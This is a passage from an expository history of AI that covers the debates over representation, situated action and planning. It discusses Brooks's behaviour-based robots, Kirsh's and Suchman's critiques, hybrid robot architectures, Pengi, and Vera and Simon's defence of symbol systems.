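|---|---|---|
| No central representation | A single model that the whole system consults | Yes |
| No explicit, manipulable representation | Structures that a program can copy, take apart and recombine in order to reason | Yes, though its stored destination is fairly explicit |
| No representation at all | Any internal state that stands for something and can be wrong | No |

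Brooks's complaint about his critics is partly justified. He did mention partial models in the 1987 paper, and his target was explicit representations in particular. But he had also declined to call anything in his robots a representation, and the paper's title encouraged the broadest reading of his claim. He settled on the middle claim, which his robots support best. That claim concerns simple behaviour, however, and supporting the bolder hypothesis about the bulk of intelligence would require a robot that did far more than Allen.

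### Müller's reading

Müller argued in 2007 that representation was the wrong thing to focus on, because Brooks's robots have as much or as little of it as traditional AI. In Müller's view, they differed because Brooks rejected central control.

Müller first sets aside the features that Brooks's robots share with others. Any robot has a body and is somewhere in the world, and every AI researcher wants intelligent behaviour. He then distinguishes three cases that bear on representation. Smoke carries information about fire for anyone who can draw the inference. An F on an exam represents failure for the people who use the grading system. A pattern in the brain might represent heat on a fingertip because that is its function in the body, even if nobody interprets it, although Müller leaves open whether any representations of this last kind exist.

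Müller illustrates the difference with a "weather rock" that hangs from a tree at an Australian club. A sign explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. Visitors can read the weather from the rock, but the rock does not represent anything for itself. Müller thinks the same is true of the symbols of traditional AI. A 20 in a computer's memory looks like a representation because programmers read it as one, while the setting of some logic gates in one of Brooks's robots does not, because nobody reads it. But the machine runs in the same way however people interpret its parts. So Allen's numbers represent something for Allen if and only if Shakey's entries represent something for Shakey.

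This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Allen lacks representations because its numbers are hard to read, but it leaves out a difference in how the two robots use their internal states. Shakey's planner could work out the result of a possible push and compare it with the goal, whereas Allen's sonar map only guided the next movement. This difference does not depend on whether a programmer looks at either machine.

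Müller mentions this difference but treats it as part of central control, which he describes as control "through models and plans". But an engineer could build a system that has models and no central control, by giving each of several independent modules its own model to plan with and putting none of them in charge. Brooks rejected both a central model and a central "locus of control", and Müller treats the two as one.

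Müller hoped that giving up central control would let AI produce fully intelligent agents, though not conscious ones, because he thought consciousness requires a central agent. The robot Allen is little evidence for this, because a programmer could replace its modules with a single central loop that reads the sonars, adds up the forces and the pull of the destination, and moves the robot. If the loop ran often enough, the robot would go round the person in much the same way. Allen could cope with the person because it measured its surroundings every second and acted on the latest measurement, which a robot with a central controller can also do.

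## How far action without concepts can go

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), a reply printed directly after Brooks's paper, asked how much of human life works like Allen's detour round the person. Kirsh put Brooks's position as a number, asking whether 97% of human activity is free of concepts and runs on mechanisms that people share with insects. He had revised the reply by January 1988, before Brooks's group finished its most capable robots.

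Kirsh asked about concepts because the messages inside Brooks's robots might already count as representations, and having a concept takes more than having a representation. Someone who has the concept of red can apply it to apples, paint or anything else they can think about, and can consider whether a thing might be red when it isn't. Someone who has the concept of a dog knows that dogs feel pain, which nobody can see by looking at one, and may therefore decide not to hit a dog. A vision program that marks an edge in a picture has a representation but no concept, because the rest of the system can't use that edge in a thought about something else. Kirsh was sure that chimpanzees have concepts and praying mantises don't, and thought dogs might have something similar.

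### What a situation can determine

Kirsh took Brooks's work seriously as a theory of action. He described its theme as "representation can be exchanged for control". A creature that looks in the right place at the right moment, and switches the right activities on and off, may not need a description of its surroundings. In a building where every door has right angles, for example, a robot might recognise doors by finding a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions. This method works as long as the robot stays upright and the kinds of door in the building don't change.

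Kirsh's main example is the jigsaw puzzle, which he called "perceptually hard but intellectually simple". The player looks at a gap and at several pieces that might fill it. If the player can't tell by looking which piece fits, they try one, and the misfit shows which bump or corner matters. The player doesn't have to work out the overall shape of every piece. Planning ahead is also unnecessary, because putting one piece where it belongs never prevents another from going where it belongs.

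A situation can therefore determine what to do only if the agent can perceive enough cues from where it is, and if moves that look right don't have bad effects later that the agent can't undo. In packing a refrigerator, unlike in doing a jigsaw puzzle, a move that looks right can cause a problem later. A milk carton may fit on the only shelf tall enough for the soup pot, and a robot looking only at the carton and the shelf can't recognize the mistake until the pot arrives. Fixing it takes only some rearranging, though, so a robot that never plans could still get everything in eventually.

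### Five kinds of activity

Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that local cues usually can't determine:

- Dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict.
- Responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, as when someone takes a precaution against a future danger.
- Understanding a situation from an objective point of view, as in following a new recipe or taking advice.
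- Solving problems, such as working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a package.
- Creative activity, such as conversation, music and mime.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio later called problems of this sort "representation-hungry". Kirsh claims in his paper's abstract that concepts are either necessary for certain processes or make them computationally simpler. He didn't sort his examples into these two groups, and they differ a good deal.

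A robot can sometimes respond to other agents without concepts. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that Brooks's group converted into robots, chased whatever moved in front of them, while a lower layer kept them from hitting it. The whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Kirsh's point is stronger when the effect of an action depends on how somebody else will interpret it. A card player considering a bluff has to think about how the opponent would interpret a large bet or a small one. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without a concept of the opponent.

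Simple machines can also respond to some things they no longer perceive. Squirt, a 50-gram robot from the same laboratory, hid in dark corners. When it heard a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it moved towards where the noise had been. Kirsh allowed for such cases, since a finite state machine can carry a little information forward in its state, but he doubted that it could handle a future with many branches. He drove home largely on autopilot, but at one point he had to choose between Torrey Pines Boulevard and the highway, and his choice depended on how he imagined the two drives. A designer could replace this choice with a rule about the time of day. Concepts are then only a more efficient way to choose, not a necessary one, unless the reasons for preferring one road keep changing.

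Taking advice is the best example of an activity that requires concepts. Suppose you hear that a friend has broken both legs in a car accident. You now expect to see someone on crutches, and can recognise your friend from further away. The speaker might have named any friend and any injury, so a designer can't wire in a response to each sentence beforehand. To use whatever it hears in this way, an agent must be able to combine "this friend" with "broken legs", and that ability is most of what Kirsh meant by having concepts.

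He offered much less argument for the creative group. He called these activities "stimulus free", but the random headings that made Allen wander were also stimulus free.

Making tea shows how the two kinds of control can share a task. Kirsh thought that pouring and stirring can run on local cues, but that someone has to make sure there is enough of everything. Suppose five people want tea and there are six biscuits. A robot that doesn't count could take a cup to each person it sees and go back for more, or boil the kettle twice. These methods work, though they waste time. But if the robot also hands two biscuits to everyone it meets, the last two people get none, and it can't recover the ones already eaten. A fixed rule of one biscuit each would prevent this, and Kirsh accepted that a creature could be "pre-tuned to the future" in some such way, though in that case the designer has done the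 thinking ahead.

Brooks could object that thinking is too slow for most of what a creature does. Kirsh answered that people in ordinary speech choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, and must use concepts to do it. Nobody knew how they did this, but the example shows that conceptual processes can be fast.

### Perception, learning and control

Kirsh's argument from perception is partly about finding the way back. A creature that explores by trial and error has to leave dead ends, so it must recognise from the front what it previously saw from behind. A stored picture of the earlier view won't match what it sees on the return. But animals often retrace their path by scent, and people leave markers, so a record that doesn't depend on the viewpoint is necessary only where marking the trail is impractical.

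Kirsh also considered how people pick things up. The hand approaches a heavy textbook differently from a paper container, which seems to require estimating the object's centre of mass, its weight and the points where fingers can press against each other. The alternative, a table listing a grasp for every object, would need a million entries for just a thousand shapes and ten grades each of hardness, smoothness and weight. This argument concerns only the resources such a table would need. Kirsh also granted that the estimated quantities are not concepts, since they serve only for grasping. If Kirsh was right, Brooks needed more internal description than he wanted, but a creature could have it without thinking about anything.

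Kirsh argued that representations are vital to learning because "we know of no other way" to make similarities between objects easy to find. A robot that can pick up a Coke can, for example, ought to be able to pick up a coffee cup. But if the control system for its hand looks for a streak of red and a shiny circular surface, it will not respond to the cup. An engineer can add a layer for cups and another for jars, but all these objects can be treated as the same case if they are described as upright, hollow and about as wide as the hand.

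At least for grasping, engineers no longer have to work out what different objects have in common. In 2018 Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on about 580,000 grasp attempts by robot arms, and it then succeeded with unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. Something in the network must still treat different objects as alike, as Kirsh would have expected.

Kirsh's arguments about control concern a household robot that goes to the refrigerator to make a midnight snack. In what he called the "refrigerator model of desire", the robot opens the door, looks in and chooses according to its strongest want. Each want builds up like the charge in a capacitor, and thirst ranks below hunger but above the look of the food. Kirsh objected that people weigh taste, comfort, diet and much else, and that these do not form a fixed ranking.

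That objection is not enough by itself, because Allen weighed obstacles against its destination by simple addition, and a kitchen robot could add up scores for taste and diet in the same way. Kirsh's better example is a choice between "filboid sludge" for breakfast and a chit for a five-course lunch. The chit has no taste to score, and it is worth having only to someone who knows what it stands for and can wait until noon. A programmer could give chits their own score, but tomorrow the reason for leaving the cake alone might be a note about guests coming. The robot can manage without concepts if the set of reasons is fixed, but not if anything it learns about the world might turn out to be a reason.

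The same robot must also recover when something goes wrong. Kirsh compared it to a radio repairer who has tried the usual adjustments without success and has to reason about how the set works, because different faults can produce the same symptom. A designer could list all the faults and remedies in an enormous state machine. But the designer would have used concepts to draw up the list, so the argument is again about how much work is needed and whether the designer or the robot does it.

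Kirsh concluded only that any plausible household robot will have to use symbolic representations "at least sometimes". Whether 97% of life is free of concepts depends on how one counts. Brooks could be right about most of the hours but wrong about most of the tasks, because walking fills many hours but is one ability, whereas a world full of language and rules contains a vast number of different tasks.

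In 1990 Brooks gave a general reply to critics who named things his robots couldn't do. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, so a young approach should also be free to take one domain at a time. This is a fair answer to impatience, but it doesn't answer Kirsh's arguments from advice and from the chit, which give a reason to expect that more layers of the same kind would not be enough. In the same paper, Brooks listed combining more than a dozen or so behaviours among the problems still to solve.

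### Agents without bodies

In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993) argued that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research, even for people who want to study complete agents in real environments. An operating system is also a real environment, where experiments are inexpensive and researchers can avoid problems of perception and movement that Etzioni considered peripheral.

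His group built a "softbot", or software robot, for the operating system UNIX. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) called it Rodney, presumably after Brooks, in *Building Softbots for UNIX*. A user could tell it, for instance, to compress at midnight every file larger than 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for a week. Rodney had the parts that Brooks wanted to do without, including a planner and a central store of beliefs. But unlike a block world, its surroundings changed as users logged in and out and files moved or disappeared, and no program could know every file on every machine it could reach.

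Unlike STRIPS, the planner therefore marked each statement as true, false or unknown, and distinguished commands that change the world from commands that only observe it. Suppose a user wants to delete the file named "core-dump". A planner that treats making such a file as equally good as finding one could rename the user's paper "core-dump" and then delete it. Rodney had a separate type of goal, "find-out", which it normally met by observing. It also alternated between planning and acting, so it could list a directory and then continue the plan based on what was there.

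Rodney is a good counterexample to the idea that an agent in a changing environment must give up central models. It is a weaker answer to Brooks's complaint that researchers do the abstraction for their programs. A file comes with a name, a size and a date, unlike a chair in a camera picture, and calling perception peripheral assumes what Brooks denied. Etzioni's choice of environment has nevertheless lasted. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) had the program act through mail and file transfer. Etzioni recalled in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup* that Excite bought Netbot, a company based on the technology, in 1997. Many of today's agents based on language models also work by issuing commands to a computer and reading what comes back.

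### Herbert, Genghis and Toto

Brooks's group meanwhile built the can collector that Kirsh had used as an example. The robot, called Herbert, wandered through offices at MIT, took empty soda cans from people's desks and carried them home. It had 30 infrared sensors for nearby obstacles and a laser system that produced a depth image of 256 by 32 points every second, with a range of about 12 feet. Jonathan Connell programmed it, and his *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989) describes more than 40 behaviours running on 24 small processors. Fifteen of the behaviours controlled the arm.

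These behaviours did not send each other messages. Each had its own sensors, and a network of fixed priorities decided which one controlled the motors. When the laser found something shaped like a can, Herbert drove until its arm was in line with the object. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. When the hand reached the can, the can broke an infrared beam between the two fingers, which made them close. So if somebody held a can between the fingers, Herbert took it and pulled in its arm as if it had found the can on its own.

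Herbert's hand bears on Kirsh's example of the cup. The reflex that closed its fingers used an even cruder cue than the streak of red Kirsh had imagined, so they would have closed on a coffee cup just as they did on a can. They would also have closed on a full cup. The reflex generalises well only as long as the differences between objects don't matter.

Herbert was also very unreliable, and Gat knew of no record of it completing an entire can retrieval without a fault. No later subsumption robot matched its abilities. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with the architecture, reported in 1991 that communication through the world often failed because similar states could mean different things. On a robot like Herbert, stationary wheels might mean that a can is within reach or that a chair is in the way.

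Genghis, a six-legged robot, was much more successful. It was 35 centimetres long, weighed about a kilogram and had two motors per leg, one to swing it and one to lift it. Brooks built its controller in stages from 57 finite state machines (*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, 1989). Thirty-two of them were enough for simple walking, with five for each leg and two for the whole robot.

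Walking comes from a few reflexes. A raised leg swings forward, and another reflex then puts it down. One of the two shared machines adds up the angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive, and adjusts them until the sum is zero. If one leg swings 25 degrees forward, the other five each move about 5 degrees back. Because their feet are on the ground, this moves the body forward. The other shared machine controls which legs lift. In one version, it lifts three at a time, every 1.2 seconds.

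With only these machines, Genghis pitched and rolled badly on rough ground. Brooks added machines that made a leg give way when the force on it was too high, and others that switched off this response when the body tilted steeply. On a test course with a 5-centimetre obstacle, the spread of the pitch readings fell from 3.59 to 2.33 and then to 1.92 units of the tilt sensor. Further machines used infrared sensors to make the robot follow a slowly walking person. Brooks never had to change the earlier machines. The result is impressive, but it does not weaken Kirsh's argument, because he had put walking at the reactive end of his scale.

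Toto, the robot with a map of landmarks, comes closer to what Kirsh doubted was possible without concepts. As it followed walls, it recognised walls, corridors and cluttered areas as landmarks. It assigned each new landmark to an idle behaviour and linked the behaviours for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from that place along the links and guided the robot from one landmark to the next. Toto could therefore head for places beyond the range of its sensors. But its representations of places were not concepts in Kirsh's sense, because the robot could use them only to keep track of where it was and to travel.

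### Planners above reactive layers

Other engineers concluded that robots needed both reflexes and plans. In 1989 a small robot called Tooth began collecting styrofoam coffee cups and carrying them to a light bulb. It had two microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Its program had layers, but a higher layer gave advice to a lower one instead of overriding it. Tooth and its outdoor successor, Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat notes that Herbert had attempted much more. Giving either Tooth or Rocky III another task required rewriting its program.

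By 1991 at least three groups had independently found nearly the same remedy. Gat led one of them and Peter Bonasso another. The third solution came from Connell, who after programming Herbert designed a robot that combined subsumption with symbolic planning. Their designs have three parts that run at the same time:

- The controller links sensors to motors through simple behaviours such as following a wall. It stores almost nothing, and whatever it does store soon expires.
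- The sequencer chooses which behaviour should run and reacts when one fails. It remembers what has happened but does not search through possible futures.
- The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning a route. The controller may switch behaviours several times before it has an answer.

In Bonasso's design, the deliberator gives the sequencer a plan to carry out, whereas in Gat's, the sequencer has control and queries the deliberator when needed.

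The three parts worked together in Alfred, a foot-wide robot that Gat describes from a 1993 contest. In one event it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map of the maze but did not know its own position. Alfred drove to the nearest surface and tried to follow it for two metres, to make sure that it was a wall and not a box. Then it kept following the wall and recorded every turn. After each turn the deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the map, until only one position fitted. Alfred could then plan routes to the places where the coffeepot might be. It had no sensor for coffeepots, so people had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot. Alfred was the only robot to finish the event, and one person had written its code for the contest in three days.

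Even Alfred's controller needed some memory. When sonar beams glance off a wall, the wall seems to vanish, and a robot that relies only on its latest reading will turn towards the apparent gap and hit the wall. Alfred ignored any reading much longer than the last good one and returned to its earlier heading. If it travelled two metres without a good reading, it stopped. Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model fails here over a few centimetres, because sensors don't always measure the world accurately.

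Alfred supports Brooks's view of how to control movement. Its basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines of code, and Gat called its planning, an exhaustive search of a small maze, "trivial and uninteresting". But Alfred also supports Kirsh's view that something more is needed, because the robot could not have worked out which way to go from any reading taken inside the maze. Gat similarly argued that when planning turned out not to be sufficient, some people in the field wrongly inferred that it was unnecessary.

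The hybrids give less support to Kirsh's claims about concepts. People had already done the abstraction that Brooks complained about when they gave Alfred its map in two forms, one showing the open space and one describing the walls. No one could have given it a useful hint in the middle of the maze, either. The designs also owe more to Shakey than one would expect from the arguments of the 1980s. Shakey already had a planner, a program that monitored the plan, and lower-level reflexes. The newer robots ran these parts side by side and let the lower ones act without waiting for the planner. In May 1999 a program with a planner and an executive of this kind briefly controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, millions of kilometres from Earth.

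### Cog and the vacuum cleaner

In 1993, rather than add a planner, Brooks began work with Lynn Andrea Stein on Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. They hoped it would learn to think by building on its bodily experience, starting with looking and reaching and moving on to more abstract tasks. In a later paper, "From earwigs to humans", Brooks alluded to Kirsh's title and acknowledged that work on behaviour-based robots had mostly copied insects.

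Cog learned to follow moving things with its eyes and to reach for what it saw. It could find faces, and it could turn a crank or saw wood using simple oscillating circuits that adjusted its arm movements to feedback from the task. The project ended around 2003 without reaching any of the harder activities on Kirsh's list. That doesn't prove that the approach can't work, since ten years is a short time for such a goal, but Brooks had said it could cover human intelligence, and Cog was its main test.

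The commercial results were better. Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle, who had helped to build Genghis, and Helen Greiner. Ars Electronica (1993), an Austrian festival of art and technology, listed vacuum-cleaning robots among the MIT group's machines. In 2002 iRobot began to sell the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot that cleaned floors without a map. It moved in spirals, followed walls and turned away when it bumped into something. It went over some places many times but eventually reached most of the floor. The company has sold tens of millions of robots, far more than anyone has sold with a planner like Shakey's.

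In 2015 iRobot added a camera and a map to its most expensive model. A robot can clean a whole floor without a map, but a map saves it from covering the same ground again. To have the original Roomba clean only the kitchen, owners had to carry it there and shut the door. From 2018 owners could instead name the rooms on the robot's map and tell it to clean the kitchen. Following that instruction is a simple form of taking advice, and it requires an internal representation of the kitchen.

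## Plans and situated action

Like Brooks, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), questioned the assumption that intelligent action consists of carrying out a plan. According to *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the thesis behind her 1987 book, cognitive scientists held that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it at any level of detail. Suchman argued for a view she called situated action, in which what people do depends mainly on their circumstances. In this view, people make plans, consult them as they act and use them afterwards to explain what happened, but a plan does not produce the action as a program would. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) calls the book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science.

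### Plans as maps

Suchman compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it, but the traveller then has to match the map to the ground. The shopping list "beans, butter, bacon, bread" similarly specifies what to bring home, but not which aisle to start in or how to choose between two brands of butter. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose work Suchman drew on, argued that instructions are always incomplete because whoever follows them has to work out what they refer to in the situation at hand.

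Suchman's best-known example is a canoeist about to run some rapids. The canoeist may study the river and choose a route, but once in the water, she wrote, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. She acknowledged that the plan still helps put the canoe in a good position for using those skills.

Suchman argued that even when everything goes to plan, people have to do things the plan does not specify. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) says that readers commonly mistake this for the claim that situated action begins where a plan fails. A canoeist who keeps to the chosen route must still respond to every current. Shakey's designers could have agreed with this much, since the robot's lower-level routines filled in details that STRIPS had left open. But those routines were also programs, and Suchman held that nobody could ever fully specify the abilities that people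 use.

### The photocopier study

The study began with complaints that one of Xerox's large photocopiers was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. They were visibly confused, but she couldn't tell why, so she decided she needed video. One of her early films shows Newell and the computational linguist Ron Kaplan struggling to make two-sided copies.

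The main study examined a computerised "expert help system" that PARC then had for the copier. The user answered some questions about the job, and the system used the answers to select a goal and a corresponding plan of steps. A screen showed instructions for each step in words and drawings. The last instruction on each display was for an action that the copier could detect, such as pressing a button or closing a cover, and this action brought up the next display.

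The program first checked whether the user had done the last step. If not, it checked that step's preconditions, went back to whichever earlier step would satisfy a missing one, and continued from there. PLANEX had supervised Shakey in much the same way. This let the copier skip instructions that were unnecessary the second time, although it had no record of the first.

Suchman filmed pairs of people who had never used the copier. Newell and Simon had asked people to think aloud while solving problems alone, but Suchman's pairs talked because they had to agree on what to do. She wanted a record that did not depend on anybody's later account, including her own. She transcribed each film in four columns, with the users on the left and the copier on the right. The outer columns contained what only one side had access to. One listed the users' talk and the actions the copier did not detect, and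 the other listed the designer's reasons for each response. The inner columns contained the actions the copier detected and the effects the users could see or hear.

The second column had far fewer entries than the first. Suchman could follow what the users were trying to do because she heard them read the instructions aloud and ask each other questions, and saw them point at parts of the machine. The copier detected only a few changes to its own state, which she compared to having access to the users' actions "through a pin-hole".

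An example of a breakdown shows why this mattered. The example is invented, but each step follows Suchman's description of the design. The display shows two users instructions to place a page face down and close the cover, and they misread the drawing.

| Users' talk and undetected actions | Detected action | Effect for the users | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They discuss the drawing and lay the page face up | None | The first display stays on | The job has not started |
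| They agree that the page is in place | Closing the cover | Printing starts and a second display appears | A closed cover means that the page is in place |
| They take the new display as a sign that they were right | None | A blank sheet comes out | The job is going to plan |
| They reread the second display to find their mistake | None | The second display stays on | The job is going to plan |

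The users were now looking in the wrong place, because the second display implied that they had carried out every instruction on the first one correctly, although the copier had detected only the last of them. Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path. She also described false alarms, in which users thought something had gone wrong when it hadn't. A repeated instruction, for example, could mean either that they should do the same with the next page or that their last attempt had failed.

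A human helper would probably have noticed the page. Suchman cites a 1982 study by Burke of people explaining how to assemble a toy water pump. Being able to respond to the learner mattered more than whether they spoke or wrote. Face to face, they gave a minimal description, watched what the learner did and added more only if needed.

The users' own efforts to make sense of the copier made the trouble harder to notice. In an experiment by Garfinkel, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found sensible advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, the students decided the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper reason. Suchman thought people treated computers the same way. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA, which imitated conversation by turning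 users' own sentences into replies, had seemed intelligent to many people. Weizenbaum pointed out that ELIZA worked by concealing its lack of understanding, whereas useful conversation requires both sides to reveal misunderstandings so that these can be corrected.

The films are good evidence that this help system could not detect what its users were doing, but weaker evidence about machines in general, because a camera over the glass would have detected the face-up page. Suchman's answer is that a designer cannot list in advance everything that might matter, as Dreyfus had also argued about contexts. In 2021 she still thought that engineers had made little progress towards machines capable of social interaction. That judgement is now out of date. Users can answer a language model's clarifying questions, correct it and show it a photograph of the copier, all without anyone having written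 a plan for the conversation. But a model that receives only a typed question still has no information about the page on the glass unless the user mentions it.

### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at MIT, took up Suchman's idea that everyday life is mostly improvisation and built Pengi (1987), a program that improvised as it played the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks. Bees chase the penguin, which can kill them by kicking blocks at them. A planner like STRIPS would do badly here, because the bees move unpredictably and every kick changes the maze.

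Pengi combined a visual system with a network of logic gates. The visual system could carry out a few simple operations, such as placing a marker on the nearest bee, keeping it there as the bee moved, and checking whether two marked things were in line or the path between them was clear. The network took the results and immediately produced the next move and the next visual operations. The network stored nothing between moves, so the markers were almost Pengi's only memory. The game supplied the position and type of every object, so Pengi did not have to find bees in a picture. Brooks's complaint that researchers do the abstraction for their programs therefore applies to Pengi as well.

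Suppose the penguin is in column 2 of some row, with a block next to it in column 3 and a bee in column 7. Pengi could choose its move as follows:

1. Place a marker on the nearest bee, which is now "the bee I'm attacking".
2. Place a marker on a block in line with that bee, which is now "the block I'm going to kick".
3. Check that nothing lies between the block and the bee.
4. Check that the penguin is next to the block, on the side away from the bee.
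5. Kick the block.

If the fourth check fails, the penguin moves towards the right side of the block. If another bee comes close, the visual system marks it as "the bee chasing me now", and the rule for running away overrides the rule for kicking. Once that bee turns away, the rule for running no longer applies, and the penguin resumes its attack if the first bee is still in line with a block, even though Pengi has not stored an intention to do so.

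Agre and Chapman called such representations "indexical-functional", and Agre later called them deictic, from the Greek for pointing. They contrasted them with the usual database, which might contain AT(BEE23, 7, 4) and a similar entry for every other bee, all of which the program would have to keep up to date. Its rule for running away would contain a variable: for any *x*, if *x* is a bee and *x* is chasing me, run away from *x*. To apply the rule, the program would have to search for a value of *x*. Pengi's rule has no variable, because the visual system has already picked out the bee doing the chasing. If another bee takes over the chase, the marker moves to it and the rule stays the same.

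With this method, Pengi had no way to determine whether the bee chasing it was the same one that had chased it a minute earlier. This makes no difference in Pengo, because all the bees are equally dangerous. But if a game required the player to kill identical-looking bees in the order they hatched, a program would need something like BEE23, a label that stays with one bee whatever it is doing.

The 1987 version could escape from bees and get behind blocks to kick them, but it did not play well. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) also thought the game too easy to prove much, because everything that matters is on the screen and the player controls only one character. Kirsh had made the same point about jigsaw puzzles, where the player can see what to do next.

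### Ginsberg's objection

In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg argued that "universal plans", which specify a response to every possible situation in advance, could not scale up, and he counted Pengi as an example. If a situation consists of *n* features that are each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Twenty features give about a million, and forty about a trillion. A circuit can be much smaller than a full table of situations and responses if many situations call for the same response. But Ginsberg argued that most possible tables have no such regularity, so the circuits for them would also grow exponentially. A planner, by contrast, has to work out a response only for the situations it meets.

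Chapman replied with Blockhead, a program that stacked lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form 4,596,553 different sets of stacks, even ignoring where the stacks stand. Blockhead did not need an impractically large table with a row for each, because the same few operations worked for every arrangement. To find out whether it could move a block, it placed one marker on the block, moved another up the stack until it passed the top, and then brought the second marker down by one. If both markers were in the same place, the block was clear. Otherwise, the program first removed the block at the top of the stack.

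Ginsberg's argument is correct about most tables, but the tables that are useful for games and stacks of blocks are very unusual. Chapman showed that a designer who finds the right regularities can keep the circuit small, and machine learning can now do much of the work of finding them. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks to play 49 Atari video games from recent screen images, without looking ahead. In 29 games the networks reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to fetch a key before getting any points, the network scored nothing, mainly because random play so rarely earned a reward that the network had almost nothing to learn from.

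### Vera and Simon's argument

In 1993 Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera published a long attack on situated action in *Cognitive Science*, which printed it with four replies and two rejoinders. Vera and Simon argued that situated systems were themselves symbol systems, and that some older symbolic programs had already done what advocates of situated action wanted. If so, situated action did not threaten the physical symbol system hypothesis.

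Vera and Simon defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, in the sense Newell and Simon had given "designates" in 1976. For example, the sight of a cat might produce the symbol CAT in memory, and another symbol might set off the movements of stroking it. Pengi's marker is a symbol by this definition, because it picks out a bee and the program uses it to respond to the bee. Agre and Chapman had said that Pengi did not use symbols in the traditional sense, since a marker could stand for different bees at different times. Vera and Simon replied that the same is true of "that bee" and "she", which everyone counts as symbols.

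They also described a symbolic program that works like Pengi. It solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from peg A to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One well-known method stores a list of goals and proceeds without checking the pegs. If somebody moves a disk unexpectedly, the list no longer fits the arrangement of the disks, and a program using this method cannot recover.

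The program that Vera and Simon preferred looks at the pegs before every move. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on C. If something blocks that disk, it finds the largest blocking disk and tries to move it to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disk that can move. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, it does this:

| Largest disk not on C | Largest disk blocking it | Move |
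|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, which disk 1 blocks in turn | 1 to C |
| 3 | 2 | 2 to B |
| 3 | 1 | 1 to B |
| 3 | None | 3 to C |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to A |
| 2 | None | 2 to C |
| 1 | None | 1 to C |

If somebody moves a disk between turns, the program continues from the new position. "The largest disk not on C" is a deictic description, like "the bee chasing me now", because it applies to different disks at different times. Vera and Simon added that people new to the puzzle often work this way and begin to plan moves of whole piles with practice. This is the reverse of the Dreyfus brothers' account, in which beginners follow rules and experts respond to the situation, though a three-peg puzzle is very different from a skill like driving.

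Vera and Simon's most practical example was Navlab, a driverless vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University that had travelled at more than 40 miles per hour on a public highway. In one version, a neural network that had learned from a human driver did the steering. The network could follow a road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a planner with a map made such decisions. Navlab therefore combined planning with quick reactions, as Alfred and the other hybrid robots did. Vera and Simon believed that even the steering network was symbolic. Dean Pomerleau, who had built it, disagreed, and this dispute led him and Touretzky to complain that such a broad reading makes the hypothesis true by default.

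Vera and Simon thought Suchman's canoe example was wrong. They argued that canoeists who expect to abandon their plan should stay out of the water, and they cited stunt performers, who say that nearly all their work is planning. They held that a good plan is a strategy that contains a rough path down the river and ways of getting back to it after avoiding a rock, and that it reduces the number of emergencies in which the canoeist has to improvise.

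Vera and Simon also objected to an argument from experience that Suchman and Winograd took from Heidegger. A practised driver is aware of the road but not of the steering wheel, which suggests that the driver isn't reasoning about the wheel. They replied that we can't tell whether a process uses symbols from whether the person is aware of it. Their model of the driver contains the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", and the driver need not notice either the condition or the action. This answers the argument from experience, but it doesn't establish that the rule is in the driver's head.

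### The replies

William Clancey had spent years working on expert systems, whose methods he now criticised. In *Situated Action*, his reply to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) distinguished two kinds of symbol. First-person symbols are things an agent itself perceives and interprets, such as a sentence on a page, a sketch or words that people say silently to themselves. Third-person symbols are patterns that an outside observer interprets, as when a biologist reads DNA as a code, though the organism does not. Clancey accepted that Pengi's markers stand for things in the third-person sense. He explained that when researchers said such systems had no symbols, they meant first-person ones.

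Clancey thought that Vera and Simon's definition put vending machines, cats and people in the same category and therefore explained nothing about any of them. He agreed that programs can describe human behaviour and even predict it, but he denied that the brain works by storing and retrieving such descriptions. MYCIN, for example, applied a rule that pregnant patients have a weaker resistance to infection, but a doctor had to interpret the rule when deciding whether to enter a woman who had missed a period as pregnant.

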